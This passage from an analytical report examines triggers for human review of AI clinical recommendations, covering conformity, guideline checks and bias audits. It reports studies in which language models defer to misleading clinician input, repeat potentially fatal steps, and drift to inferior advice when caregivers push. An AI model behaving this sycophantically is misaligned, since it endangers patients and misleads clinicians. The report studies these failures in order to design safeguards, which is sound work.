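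The rule could also encourage defensive practice, because a physician who overrules the AI leaves a record of having received a warning. In *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, Xie, Liu and Liu (2026) suggest that when patients bring AI advice to appointments, ignoring a clearly safety-relevant claim may increase professional risk under existing negligence standards. Going along with the AI avoids both the record and the second opinion. If many physicians did so, disagreements would become rarer without diagnoses improving.

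The rule also offers no protection when the physician and the AI make the same mistake. How often that happens depends on how independent their judgements are.

### Why the judgements have to be independent

Suppose a physician and an AI system each judge whether 1,000 patients have a disease, and each misjudges 100 of them. If their errors are unrelated, they both misjudge the same 10 patients and disagree about 180 others. In the other two scenarios below, the AI copies the physician's answer in some or all cases.

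| | AI judges alone | AI copies in half of cases | AI always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 180 | 90 | 0 |
| AI errors that disagreement captures | 90% | 45% | 0% |
| Agreements that are right | 98.8% | 94.0% | 90.0% |

The AI is correct for 90% of patients in all three columns, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the copying. A hospital might even see fewer disagreements as a sign that the system was working well.

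The first column is optimistic because errors are usually related in practice. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* points out that the clinician and the model typically reason from the same incomplete data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Physicians can also copy the AI's diagnosis. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will let the AI diagnose first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. They suggest a purely reactive system, along with an appeal to physicians' ethics. The reactive system looks more dependable because the software can withhold the AI's answer until the physician has recorded a diagnosis.

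### What models do with a physician's opinion

Withholding the AI's answer protects the physician's judgement but not the model's. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what happens when the model sees the physician's view first. They used 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration proposed possible diagnoses and next steps 20 times per case under three conditions:

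- with the case description alone;
- with an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and sensible next steps;
- with a misleading list, which left out the right diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take.

The models had instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but their answers still moved towards the clinician's. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

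On average, expert input raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points. Since the right diagnosis was on the expert's list, some of this gain probably came from repeating it. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, with a significant drop in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

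Clinicians rated 259 of the misleading next steps on the WHO harm scale and judged 246 potentially harmful. For the 114 steps that two clinicians rated, they chose the same harm class 78% of the time. When they differed, Lopez and colleagues used the more severe rating. The table shows how many of the harmful steps the models repeated, averaged over the 21 configurations.

| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
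|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Models were less likely to repeat the more dangerous suggestions, but they still repeated about a third of the potentially fatal ones at least once. Judging by the percentages, there were only 27 potentially fatal suggestions, so each one changes a model's result by almost four points. Models might also have proposed some of the harmful steps unprompted, so a fairer measure of the clinician's influence is how much more often these steps appeared in an average answer than when the model worked alone. This increase was 34 percentage points for GPT-4o and at most half a point for Gemini 3 Pro.

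Lopez and colleagues recommend running the model many times and keeping only the steps that appear in most runs. This would remove many harmful suggestions while keeping about 73% of the helpful ones. But the table's comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a clinician normally sees one answer, not every suggestion from 20 runs.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In three models, adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored most or all of the lost diagnostic accuracy and made the models much less likely to repeat mildly or moderately harmful steps. The added sentence was less reliable at preventing them from repeating potentially fatal steps, so it can't replace a rule that triggers stricter review when the potential harm is severe.

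The misleading input was artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-4o's answers also shifted strongly towards real clinicians' notes from an earlier study. The share of answers that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

### What agreement is worth after the model has seen the physician's view

A second experiment by Lopez and colleagues gives a rough answer. After the model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for the right one if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. An ideal model would switch only when its first diagnosis was wrong.

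The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming that the physician and the model disagree, that each is equally likely to be right, and that the model then adopts the physician's view.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis | Chance that the physician is right after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
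| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 80% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

Agreement from GPT-4o is worth almost nothing here, because the model gives in to nearly any plausible argument. A switch by GPT-5 with reasoning is fairly good evidence for the physician, but it rarely happens, even when the physician is right. (The two switching rates come from different cases, so the last column is only approximate.)

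Argument quality also affected the models less consistently than Premise 3 would require of a peer. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the clinician's wrong diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched less often with reasons (43% of cases) than without them (74%).

Asking the model to reconsider can make its answers less accurate. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test of ten models in which the question "Are you sure?" lowered diagnostic accuracy, because the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

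A hospital should therefore treat the model's agreement with a physician as confirmation only if the model answered before seeing the physician's opinion. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" workflow for models that conform easily. To keep the model from influencing the physician as well, the software could run the model in the background and reveal its answer only after the physician has recorded a view. The model may still find the physician's opinion in the patient's record, for example in yesterday's note saying "probable pneumonia". The software would have to withhold such assessments, which could also remove useful information.

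### Conflict triggers in use

Breast screening comes close to this arrangement. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), known as the PRAIM study, examined the addition of AI at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Its authors include staff of Vara, which makes the software.

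The software has a "safety net" for images that the AI rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist reads the images first. If the radiologist considers them normal, an alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist decides whether to change the reading. The AI scores the images without using the radiologist's opinion.

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Screened with AI support | 260,739 |
| AI found the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
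| Radiologist had read them as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 |
| Recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Breast cancer confirmed | 204 |

The alert appeared for only 0.9% of the women, and at least 9% of alerts involved a cancer. This is a useful yield, given that only about six in every 1,000 women screened had cancer. Radiologists spent longer on safety-net examinations, with a median of 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI had not classified either way.

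Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have found some of them. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have become invasive, so some women may have had treatment they didn't need.

Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and the study's data could not show how many of these were missed cancers. A disagreement trigger is useful only if someone acts on it, and physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial also left out good advice from the AI. In PRAIM, the radiologist who had just read the images as normal also judged the alert, whereas Kempt and Nagel would have sent the disagreement to someone else. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, describe a system closer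 to their rule, in which AI reads the images after the usual two readers and flags cases for arbitration. This system also found additional cancers.

Overall, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate did not rise. This comparison is less reliable than the count of alerts because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it mainly for images it had already labelled normal, and the researchers had to adjust for this statistically. The software's "normal" labels may also have contributed to the result.

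The opposite conflict arose when radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference even though the AI had labelled them normal. Of the women examined, 20 had cancer. Here the radiologist could see the AI's label before reading the images, and nobody knows how many other suspicions it led radiologists to dismiss.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, applies the idea to whole consultations. Its AI Consult tool checks what the clinician enters in the patient's record and warns of possible errors. Bergamaschi and colleagues summarise two studies of an unnamed primary care system that appears to be this one. A quality-improvement study reported fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. In a later trial, which randomised groups rather than individual patients, documentation and treatment plans improved, but there was no statistically significant reduction in treatment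 failure within 14 days.

The tool may still benefit patients despite the trial result. Many common illnesses clear up within two weeks whatever the treatment, so better plans could easily have little effect on this outcome. But the result is a reason not to assume that fewer recorded errors mean healthier patients.

AI Consult also lacks the independence of the German safety net because it reviews the clinician's own notes, which reflect the clinician's view. If its model behaves like those that Lopez and colleagues tested, it may miss errors that it would have avoided when working alone.

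### Checking a recommendation against a guideline

Software can compare a draft with a guideline without waiting for anyone's opinion. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, automated the main steps to test AI models on guidance from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work. A hospital trigger could use much the same process:

1. Convert the guideline into a decision tree, with a branch for each type of patient.
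2. Find the branch that fits this patient.
3. Compare the actions in the draft with those on the branch.
4. Grade any departure as minor, moderate or major.

In atrial fibrillation, for instance, one branch of the guideline recommends an electric shock to restore an unstable patient's heart rhythm, while another recommends drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots in a stable outpatient. If the software picks the wrong branch, it will flag a correct draft. Finding the right guidance was harder when the patient's symptoms did not yet point to a particular disease, which is often when a physician wants help.

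The grading also needs a cut-off for escalation. Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios, and only 50.5% of the plans fully followed the guidance, compared with 70.0% when the physicians had AI advice. Escalating every departure would therefore have flagged about half of the plans they wrote without AI. Everyday plans might follow the guidance more often, since the scenarios included specialist and emergency cases, but escalating only moderate and major departures still looks more practical.

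Another difficulty is that guidance changes quickly. The researchers found clinically relevant changes on 140 topics in the US edition of BMJ Best Practice between December 2025 and September 2026. If the model and the software use different versions, they cause false alarms, but if both are out of date, their recommendations will match and no alert will appear. Letting the models search the web improved adherence to new guidance by 4.6 percentage points, but giving them the relevant guideline itself helped much more. Short excerpts worked better than full articles.

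Guidelines can also contradict one another. Bergamaschi and colleagues built 731 scenarios in which the US and international editions differ, for example on the first drug to use or the threshold for a diagnosis. The same draft can pass under one edition and fail under the other. A model trained mostly on American text may follow US practice by default, which would produce many alerts in a British hospital. The alerts would flag real departures from local guidance, but these would not necessarily be dangerous.

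Guidelines can contradict each other even within a single hospital when a patient has several diseases. If the heart guideline recommends a drug that the kidney guideline advises against, software that checks each guideline separately will flag the AI's draft recommendation whether or not it includes the drug. A hospital can reduce such alerts by deciding which guideline and edition takes precedence for each topic. It will also need to let clinicians close an alert by giving a specific reason, since no ranking will fit every patient.

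Bergamaschi and colleagues used their method to evaluate models and physicians, not to select drafts for review, so its capture rate as a review trigger is unknown. They tested only Google's Gemini models, and a Gemini model also did the grading, although they calibrated it against physicians' ratings.

### The patient's goals and the person typing

Software can detect a conflict with the patient's goals only if somebody has recorded them, and the record may be out of date. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the patient's preferences and understanding separately from the medical evidence, and sending unresolved preferences to a person. The proposal is untested, but it would prevent a draft from passing merely because its medical facts are right.

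The person using the AI may not be the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 450 cases in which an adult asked for advice about an elderly parent, a child or an animal. The simulated caregiver asked neutral questions in some conversations and wanted a clinically inferior option in others. The patient's condition stayed the same, and each conversation lasted up to five turns.

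This test looks for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what its user wants. When first asked a neutral question, all the AI systems except one small model gave appropriate advice in 88% to 96% of cases. Of the cases each system initially got right, the share it then got wrong within five turns was 10 to 51 percentage points higher when the user preferred the inferior option than when the conversation stayed neutral.

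Most failures came after the model's first reply, so a review trigger that checks only that reply would miss most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 had gone wrong in 7% of initially correct cases by its first reply to a caregiver who preferred an inferior option, 42% by its second and 70% by its fifth. Practical objections were particularly likely to lead to wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in 34% of cases when the caregiver only stated a preference and in 65% when the caregiver also stressed what was manageable.

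In 112 of the elder-care cases, Mishra and colleagues compared requests from the patient with the same requests from an adult child and found a similar effect overall. This is worrying because a competent patient may choose a medically inferior option for personal reasons, whereas a relative is supposed to follow the patient's known wishes or best interests. The models also often failed to ask what the patient wanted.

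Language models wrote the caregivers' messages and judged the advice. The researchers also stopped at the first inappropriate answer, so they did not count any later corrections. The rates may therefore differ in real conversations, but the study shows that the model's advice can depend heavily on what the user hopes to hear. A conflict trigger should compare the draft with the patient's recorded goals rather than the user's request, because advice that has shifted to suit a relative will match that request.

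### When patients bring advice from their own AI

Patients now also arrive with recommendations from AI tools that the hospital did not choose and cannot inspect. In a hypothetical example from Xie and colleagues, a patient with type 2 diabetes uses an AI tool that reads continuous glucose monitor data and suggests a higher dose of long-acting insulin. The endocrinologist advises against it because the patient has recently had episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that are missing from the data.

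Xie and colleagues would first have the clinic record what the tool recommended, which tool it was, when it gave the advice and what period the data covered. Staff would then sort the advice into one of three groups:

- Lifestyle advice is generally low-risk, and the clinician can deal with it in the ordinary conversation.
- Advice about medication, diagnosis or monitoring goes to a clinician, who records the reason for accepting, changing or rejecting it.
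- Signs of immediate danger, such as cardiac symptoms or suicidal thoughts, go straight to the existing emergency pathway.

The insulin suggestion belongs in the second group. Because it affects medication and conflicts with the recommended treatment, it would also qualify for same-day review or a specialist's opinion. But the endocrinologist is already a specialist and can explain the disagreement, so another opinion would probably add little. Confirming the low readings and showing the patient that the tool's suggestion didn't account for them would be more useful. If the tool had been given those readings and still recommended more insulin, there would be a stronger case for reviewing the endocrinologist's reasoning as well as the tool's.

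The clinic also can't tell how the patient phrased the question. A patient frustrated by high readings may have pressed for a larger dose over several messages, and Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that the tool could have recommended one as a result. A screenshot of the final answer would not show this, so the clinician should ask to see the whole conversation.

Xie and colleagues present their procedure as a proposal that still needs testing. The procedure begins when the patient reports the advice, which may be too late if they have already acted on it. In the insulin case, the clinician should first ask whether the patient has already increased the dose.

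## Equity sensitivity: when bias may distort the recommendation

A recommendation can match the guideline, the physician's view and the patient's goals and still be worse than what the same AI system would have offered another patient. Suppose two men come to an emergency department with the same headache. The AI advises a CT scan for the one with a good income and no tests for the one who sleeps in a shelter. If the guideline leaves the scan to the physician's discretion, both recommendations comply with it.

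An equity-sensitive context is a decision or patient group for which algorithmic bias could plausibly distort the recommendation. Bias here means a difference between groups in the AI's advice or accuracy that no clinical difference justifies. The label doesn't mean that the recommendation for a given patient is biased. But almost any group could plausibly be affected by some bias, so a hospital needs firmer grounds than plausibility to apply the label.

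### Three grounds that need separate evidence

The table uses a hypothetical AI system for emergency triage, where the typical dangerous error is undertriage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are).

| Ground | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI performs worse for the group | An audit finds that the system undertriages 10% of patients who need an interpreter and 5% of other patients | Stricter review of these recommendations until somebody fixes the system |
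| The group is absent from the validation data | Nobody in the validation data needed an interpreter, so the error rate is unknown | Triage by a nurse who works without the AI, while the hospital collects data |
| An error would cost the patient more | The AI wrongly sends home a man with no phone or fixed address, whom staff can't call back | A lower tolerance for error, even if the AI is equally accurate for him |

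Pan and colleagues use all three grounds without separating them. Their trigger covers known performance gaps and patients outside the validated population, while their rule for moving tasks to a stricter tier refers to "vulnerable or underserved groups".

The distinction affects when the extra review can stop. A performance gap justifies review until a new audit shows that the gap has closed. Missing validation data justifies it until someone has tested the system on the group, and the test may find no gap. The man without a phone still needs the extra review however much the model improves, because he remains vulnerable.

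His case fits better under harm severity than under bias, since the same mistake would do him more damage. A hospital that rated his vulnerability under both criteria would count it twice. But rating it under severity works only if the raters consider his social circumstances, and harm scales such as the WHO's describe injuries and treatment, not whether a patient can get back to the hospital.

### Why one physician seeing one case cannot detect bias

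To recognise the AI's advice against a scan as biased, the physician treating the man from the shelter would have to know what the AI would have advised if the patient had been wealthy. The standard name for this test is *counterfactual fairness*. A system is fair if its output would stay the same had the person's demographic attributes been different and everything else equal. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that nobody can observe this alternative for a human patient, but researchers can test it directly on a language model by changing one detail.

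Experience does little to help a physician notice that an AI is less accurate for one group of patients. If the AI is wrong for 5% of one group and 10% of another, a physician would need about 435 patients from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically, and would also need to know the right answer for every patient. A physician who treats 20 patients from the second group in a year would expect two errors, compared with one if the error rate were 5%.

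The physician's sense of what is normal may also be biased. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. A physician used to that pattern could easily see nothing wrong with an AI system that reproduces it.

For these reasons, Pan and colleagues make equity sensitivity mainly a system-level trigger, supplemented by clinicians' judgement. The institution decides in advance which contexts qualify, using local validation results, known gaps between subgroups, and "high-impact domains" that affect access, triage, diagnosis, treatment intensity or follow-up. Those domains cover most of medicine, so a hospital that treated each one as sufficient grounds for review would escalate nearly everything. It seems better to use the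 domains to decide where to audit first, and to apply the trigger only when a gap has been measured or validation data are missing.

The audit is needed even when overall accuracy is high. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats a model's accuracy as separate from the stability of its answers when demographic details change, with each needing its own test. Han and colleagues add that a service may look successful on average while systematically disadvantaging people with limited literacy, language barriers or poor digital access.

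### How the trigger can fire

The simplest mechanism is a list of contexts. If an audit shows that the AI undertriages patients who need an interpreter, the hospital adds "AI triage, interpreter needed" to the list, and the software escalates every matching case. This works only if the record shows who needs an interpreter, and the list's reliability depends on the quality of the last audit.

A second check compares the patient with the population on which the hospital validated the system. It needs a minimum number of patients for each group, because a few correct answers prove little. If the validation data include 20 patients from a group and the AI was right about all of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 patients and no errors, the upper limit is about 5%. (Both are one-sided 95% limits.)

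Clinicians can also trigger stricter review themselves, and Pan and colleagues suggest doing so when a patient seems vulnerable or the advice doesn't fit the patient's circumstances. For example, a physician may notice that the AI has recommended daily clinic visits to someone with no transport. This catches poor fit more reliably than it catches bias, since the AI might have given everyone the same advice.

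Bias research offers another method, the counterfactual rerun, which Pan and colleagues do not discuss. It works roughly like this:

1. Take a case and change one detail that should not affect care, such as the patient's race or income.
2. Run both versions several times.
3. Measure how often the answer changes between runs of the *same* version. This is the noise floor.
4. Count a difference between the versions as evidence of bias only if it clearly exceeds the noise floor.

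Leaving out the third step can produce very misleading results. Young and Matthews asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, whether patients in acute pain should get a strong opioid. When the prompt stated race and sex, two runs of an identical prompt led to different decisions 17.9% of the time. When the patient's identity changed as well, the decisions differed 19.3% of the time. A hospital that ran each version once would see the recommendation change for nearly one patient in five and might blame bias for what is mostly chance. (Such an unstable recommendation may still deserve review, but because it is uncertain.)

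An audit's result can also depend on which replacement details it uses. In another test, Young and Matthews used only names to signal race and sex, with two names for each group. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemma rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of a White man called Todd Walsh. An audit that used only Greg Baker as its reference might have reported a bias against White men when the difference was mostly due to that one name.

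Reruns also have limits. If the software changes "Black" to "White" but leaves the patient's messages as they are, the model may still pick up clues to the patient's race from the writing. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) describes preliminary evidence that models can infer many aspects of users' identities without being told. Some details can't be swapped without changing the medical problem. Abdominal pain suggests different diagnoses in a man and in a woman who could be pregnant, so a different recommendation is not a sign of bias.

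Reruns are therefore more useful as a regular audit over many cases than as a live check on one patient. An audit can average out the noise, and its results can determine which contexts go on the list.

### What tests of bias have found

The best-known case of bias in medical software predates language models. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm for deciding which patients needed extra care. According to *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness. Because less money had historically been spent on Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than White patients who were no sicker. Rerunning it with a different race recorded for a patient might not have exposed this, because the bias came from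 the spending data. Finding it required comparing the scores with how ill the patients were, so hospitals need to audit real outcomes as well as do such reruns.

The largest test of language models described here, by Omar and colleagues, was published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The advice sometimes changed even though the clinical details stayed the same. Models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

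Some disadvantaged groups were offered more care. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health evaluations far more often, even without a clinical need, when the case described the patient as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups. A review trigger based only on undertreatment would miss this bias. Instructions in the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, so an audit is still needed.

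The researchers call their results a snapshot, and the models they tested are now old. Results from newer tests are more mixed, at least for race and sex.

Young and Matthews (November 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and, for most of the models, on 50 clinician-written cases. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician-written cases, they could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in rated pain for 237 of 238 comparisons. Within single configurations, six differences remained significant after a less strict correction, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

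This is good evidence that these models don't rate pain very differently by race or sex in this kind of test. The evidence on opioids is weaker because nine of the 238 comparisons could not rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often the model offered opioids. The study also used a single prompt format, was not preregistered, and covered only smaller or older proprietary models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

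The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, the same White male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. The 93% came from Llama 3.2 3B, which also gave every identity the same pain rating in the six cases, so a system can treat all groups alike and still prescribe poorly.

A test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, also found no detectable effect of race, gender or barriers to care on triage. The test used 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). However, the confidence intervals did not rule out clinically meaningful differences (TechBriefly, *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52 of true emergencies*, 2026).

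In the same test, the advice shifted markedly towards less urgent care when the vignette played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*). If relatives or earlier notes play down some groups' symptoms more than others', a model that ignores race labels could still undertriage those groups.

In other recent audits, advice did change with patients' backgrounds. Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on pediatric triage. They added one phrase to each case, such as "uninsured" or a mention of needing an interpreter, and told the models to ignore it. Qwen2.5-7B still changed its triage level in 16.0% of comparisons. Fine-tuning it on triage cases lowered this to 5.3%, but larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable.

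Some of these changes may not reflect bias. The baseline cases had no added phrase, so the extra text itself could have altered some answers. A few of the phrases, such as arrival by ambulance or a recent hospital stay for a related complaint, may also be clinically relevant. Aljohani and colleagues sensibly count shifts towards more and less urgent levels separately. If 8% of patients moved up a level and 8% moved down, the average shift would be zero even though the model had changed its advice for 16% of patients.

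Young and Matthews summarise several further audits. Their own audit found that five proprietary models changed 9.9% to 43.8% of triage decisions when the patient's gender changed. But another group found that six models changed 2.5% to 23.7% of their actions even when the input stayed the same, so the 9.9% figure could be mostly noise. A third audit, which judged changes by patients' actual outcomes, found harmful changes in priority linked to psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not to race, language or insurance.

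The pattern also varies by model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, suggested higher transfer rates for uninsured patients but lower pain medication needs for women.

Explicit race labels seem to have less effect in several recent tests than in Omar and colleagues' study, but the tests differ too much in models and tasks to show that bias has declined. Housing, psychiatric history and substance use seem to be at least as good candidates as race for a hospital's first audit. All of this evidence comes from written or replayed cases, so it can't show how large the gaps are among a hospital's own patients.

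### Why escalating doubtful cases can widen the gap

An uncertainty trigger can fail to protect disadvantaged groups, even though the AI should be less confident where it performs worse. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) shows why. It reports tests of selective prediction, in which the system handles only the cases it is confident about, on five image and text datasets.

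One model screened chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. Such a model may give a high-confidence negative result for patients who have fluid but no tube, and these are the patients who may still need a diagnosis and treatment.

When a model handled only the half of a set of sentence pairs it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The worst-served group's error rate therefore went from 1.5 times the other group's to five times. On a set of photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model became more selective.

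Jones and colleagues tested models much simpler than today's, and chose datasets where models were known to rely on misleading shortcuts. Their results show that the problem can occur, but don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals.

An invented example shows how bias can affect a verification trigger. Group A has 900 patients and a 5% error rate, while group B has 100 patients and a 10% error rate. The trigger escalates a fifth of each group, and reviewers correct every error they see. The trigger captures 80% of A's errors but only 40% of B's, because the AI is more often confidently wrong about B.

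| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations | 45 (5%) | 10 (10%) |
| Escalated | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Wrong among those escalated | 36 | 4 |
| Yield | 20% | 20% |
| Capture rate | 80% | 40% |
| Errors left after review | 9 (1%) | 6 (6%) |

Before review, patients in group B were twice as likely as those in group A to get a wrong recommendation. After review, they were six times as likely. Group B makes up a tenth of the patients but has 40% of the remaining errors.

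The trigger still reduced the error rate by four percentage points in each group, so the absolute gap remains five points. The gap has widened when measured as a ratio, but not as a difference. Patients in group B are better off with the trigger than without it, so the example supports improving the trigger rather than removing it.

The trigger rate and the yield are the same in both groups, so a hospital that compared only these two measures would conclude that its trigger was fair. The problem shows up only in the capture rate, which can't be measured without rechecking some of the cases that nobody escalated.

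Efficiency is another reason to review more of group B. Among the 80 unescalated patients in B, 7.5% have a wrong recommendation, compared with 1.25% of the 720 in A, so an extra hour of reviewing would find six times as many errors in B as in A.

Jones and colleagues prefer to fix the model first. When they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, making the models more selective improved accuracy in every group. But this training requires knowing which group each patient in the training data belongs to, and hospitals often don't record that.

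*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) adds that a system should consider who reviews the cases it passes on. Confidence thresholds do not account for this. If the human reviewer is also less accurate for group B, or shares the AI's bias, escalation will correct fewer of B's errors than the capture rate suggests.

### Delay, discrimination and small numbers

Extra review could delay care for the people it is meant to protect. If the hospital sent the other 80 patients in group B to review, it would find six more errors, but 74 patients would wait for a check they didn't need. In an emergency department, the wait could do more harm than the errors.

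The hospital can reduce the harm from delay by letting care go ahead during the review. If the AI gives a patient who needs an interpreter a low triage level, staff could treat the patient as more urgent until a nurse has confirmed the level. The hospital should also compare waiting times between groups, and Han and colleagues recommend monitoring whether all groups have equal access to human review. These measures don't help much if reviewers are scarce. The objection that review delays care too much may well be right then, and it would be better to stop using the AI for that task until it works properly.

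A rule that triggers stricter review based on race or sex might itself discriminate, since it treats patients differently. Pan and colleagues argue that demographic data should be used to monitor for bias, not to justify different clinical treatment. This distinction is hard to apply because stricter review slows the decision, and that delay is already a difference in treatment.

A hospital can avoid singling out patients by basing the trigger for review on the task. If an audit finds that the AI underestimates pain in Black patients, the hospital could require a second review of the AI's pain recommendations for everyone. This requires many more reviews. In the example, reviewing everyone not yet escalated takes 800 reviews and finds 15 errors, whereas reviewing only group B takes 80 and finds six. A task-based trigger therefore makes most sense for uncommon, high-stakes decisions. If a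 trigger has to refer to patients, a practical need such as an interpreter is easier to defend than ethnicity because it is closer to the likely cause of the error.

Small groups are the hardest problem for the audits. With 10 errors in 100 patients, the 95% interval for group B's error rate runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. The capture rate is calculated from only those 10 errors, so an observed 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Dividing patients into smaller groups makes the estimates even less certain, but it may be necessary. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined emergency triage by sex and race together, which can reveal a problem specific to Black women that separate comparisons by sex and by race would miss.

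Chance can also produce gaps that aren't real. A hospital that compares 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the AI treats them all equally.

A hospital can collect more data where they are scarce. A random recheck of 100 unescalated cases would include about 10 patients from group B and probably find no more than one error among them. The hospital would learn much more by rechecking all 80 of group B's unescalated cases. It can also pool results across several years or with other hospitals that use the same model and settings, though a model update may make older results irrelevant. Rerunning cases with a different group label doesn't depend on how many patients a hospital has, but it tests only whether the advice changes with the label.

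If the numbers for a group remain too small, the hospital should treat the AI as insufficiently validated for that group. A wide confidence interval that includes zero difference is a poor reason to drop the extra review.

### The US rule on decision support tools

In the United States, hospitals also have to consider a federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in May 2024 under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination in health care. As adopted, the rule bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools".

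From May 2025, the rule also requires providers to make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A language model that reads a whole patient record will nearly always see the patient's age and sex, so these requirements would probably cover it. The rule doesn't require subgroup audits or second reviews, but both would be natural ways to show reasonable effort.

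The rule's definition of a tool includes methods that aren't automated, so it might also cover the verification trigger. If it does, a hospital that sent patients to slower review because of their race could have to justify the trigger under that rule.

These terms come from the 2024 text. The administration that wrote it has left office, and a later one can amend the rule or enforce it differently, so a hospital should confirm the rule's current status before relying on it.

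## Combining the criteria into a threshold

A hospital that has defined all five criteria still has to decide how many of them a recommendation must meet, and how strongly, before a second person reviews it. It could require review when any one criterion is met, as Pan and colleagues' rule does when read literally. It could also use a weighted score, or a matrix that assigns a response to each combination of ratings.

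### Any one criterion, a score or a matrix

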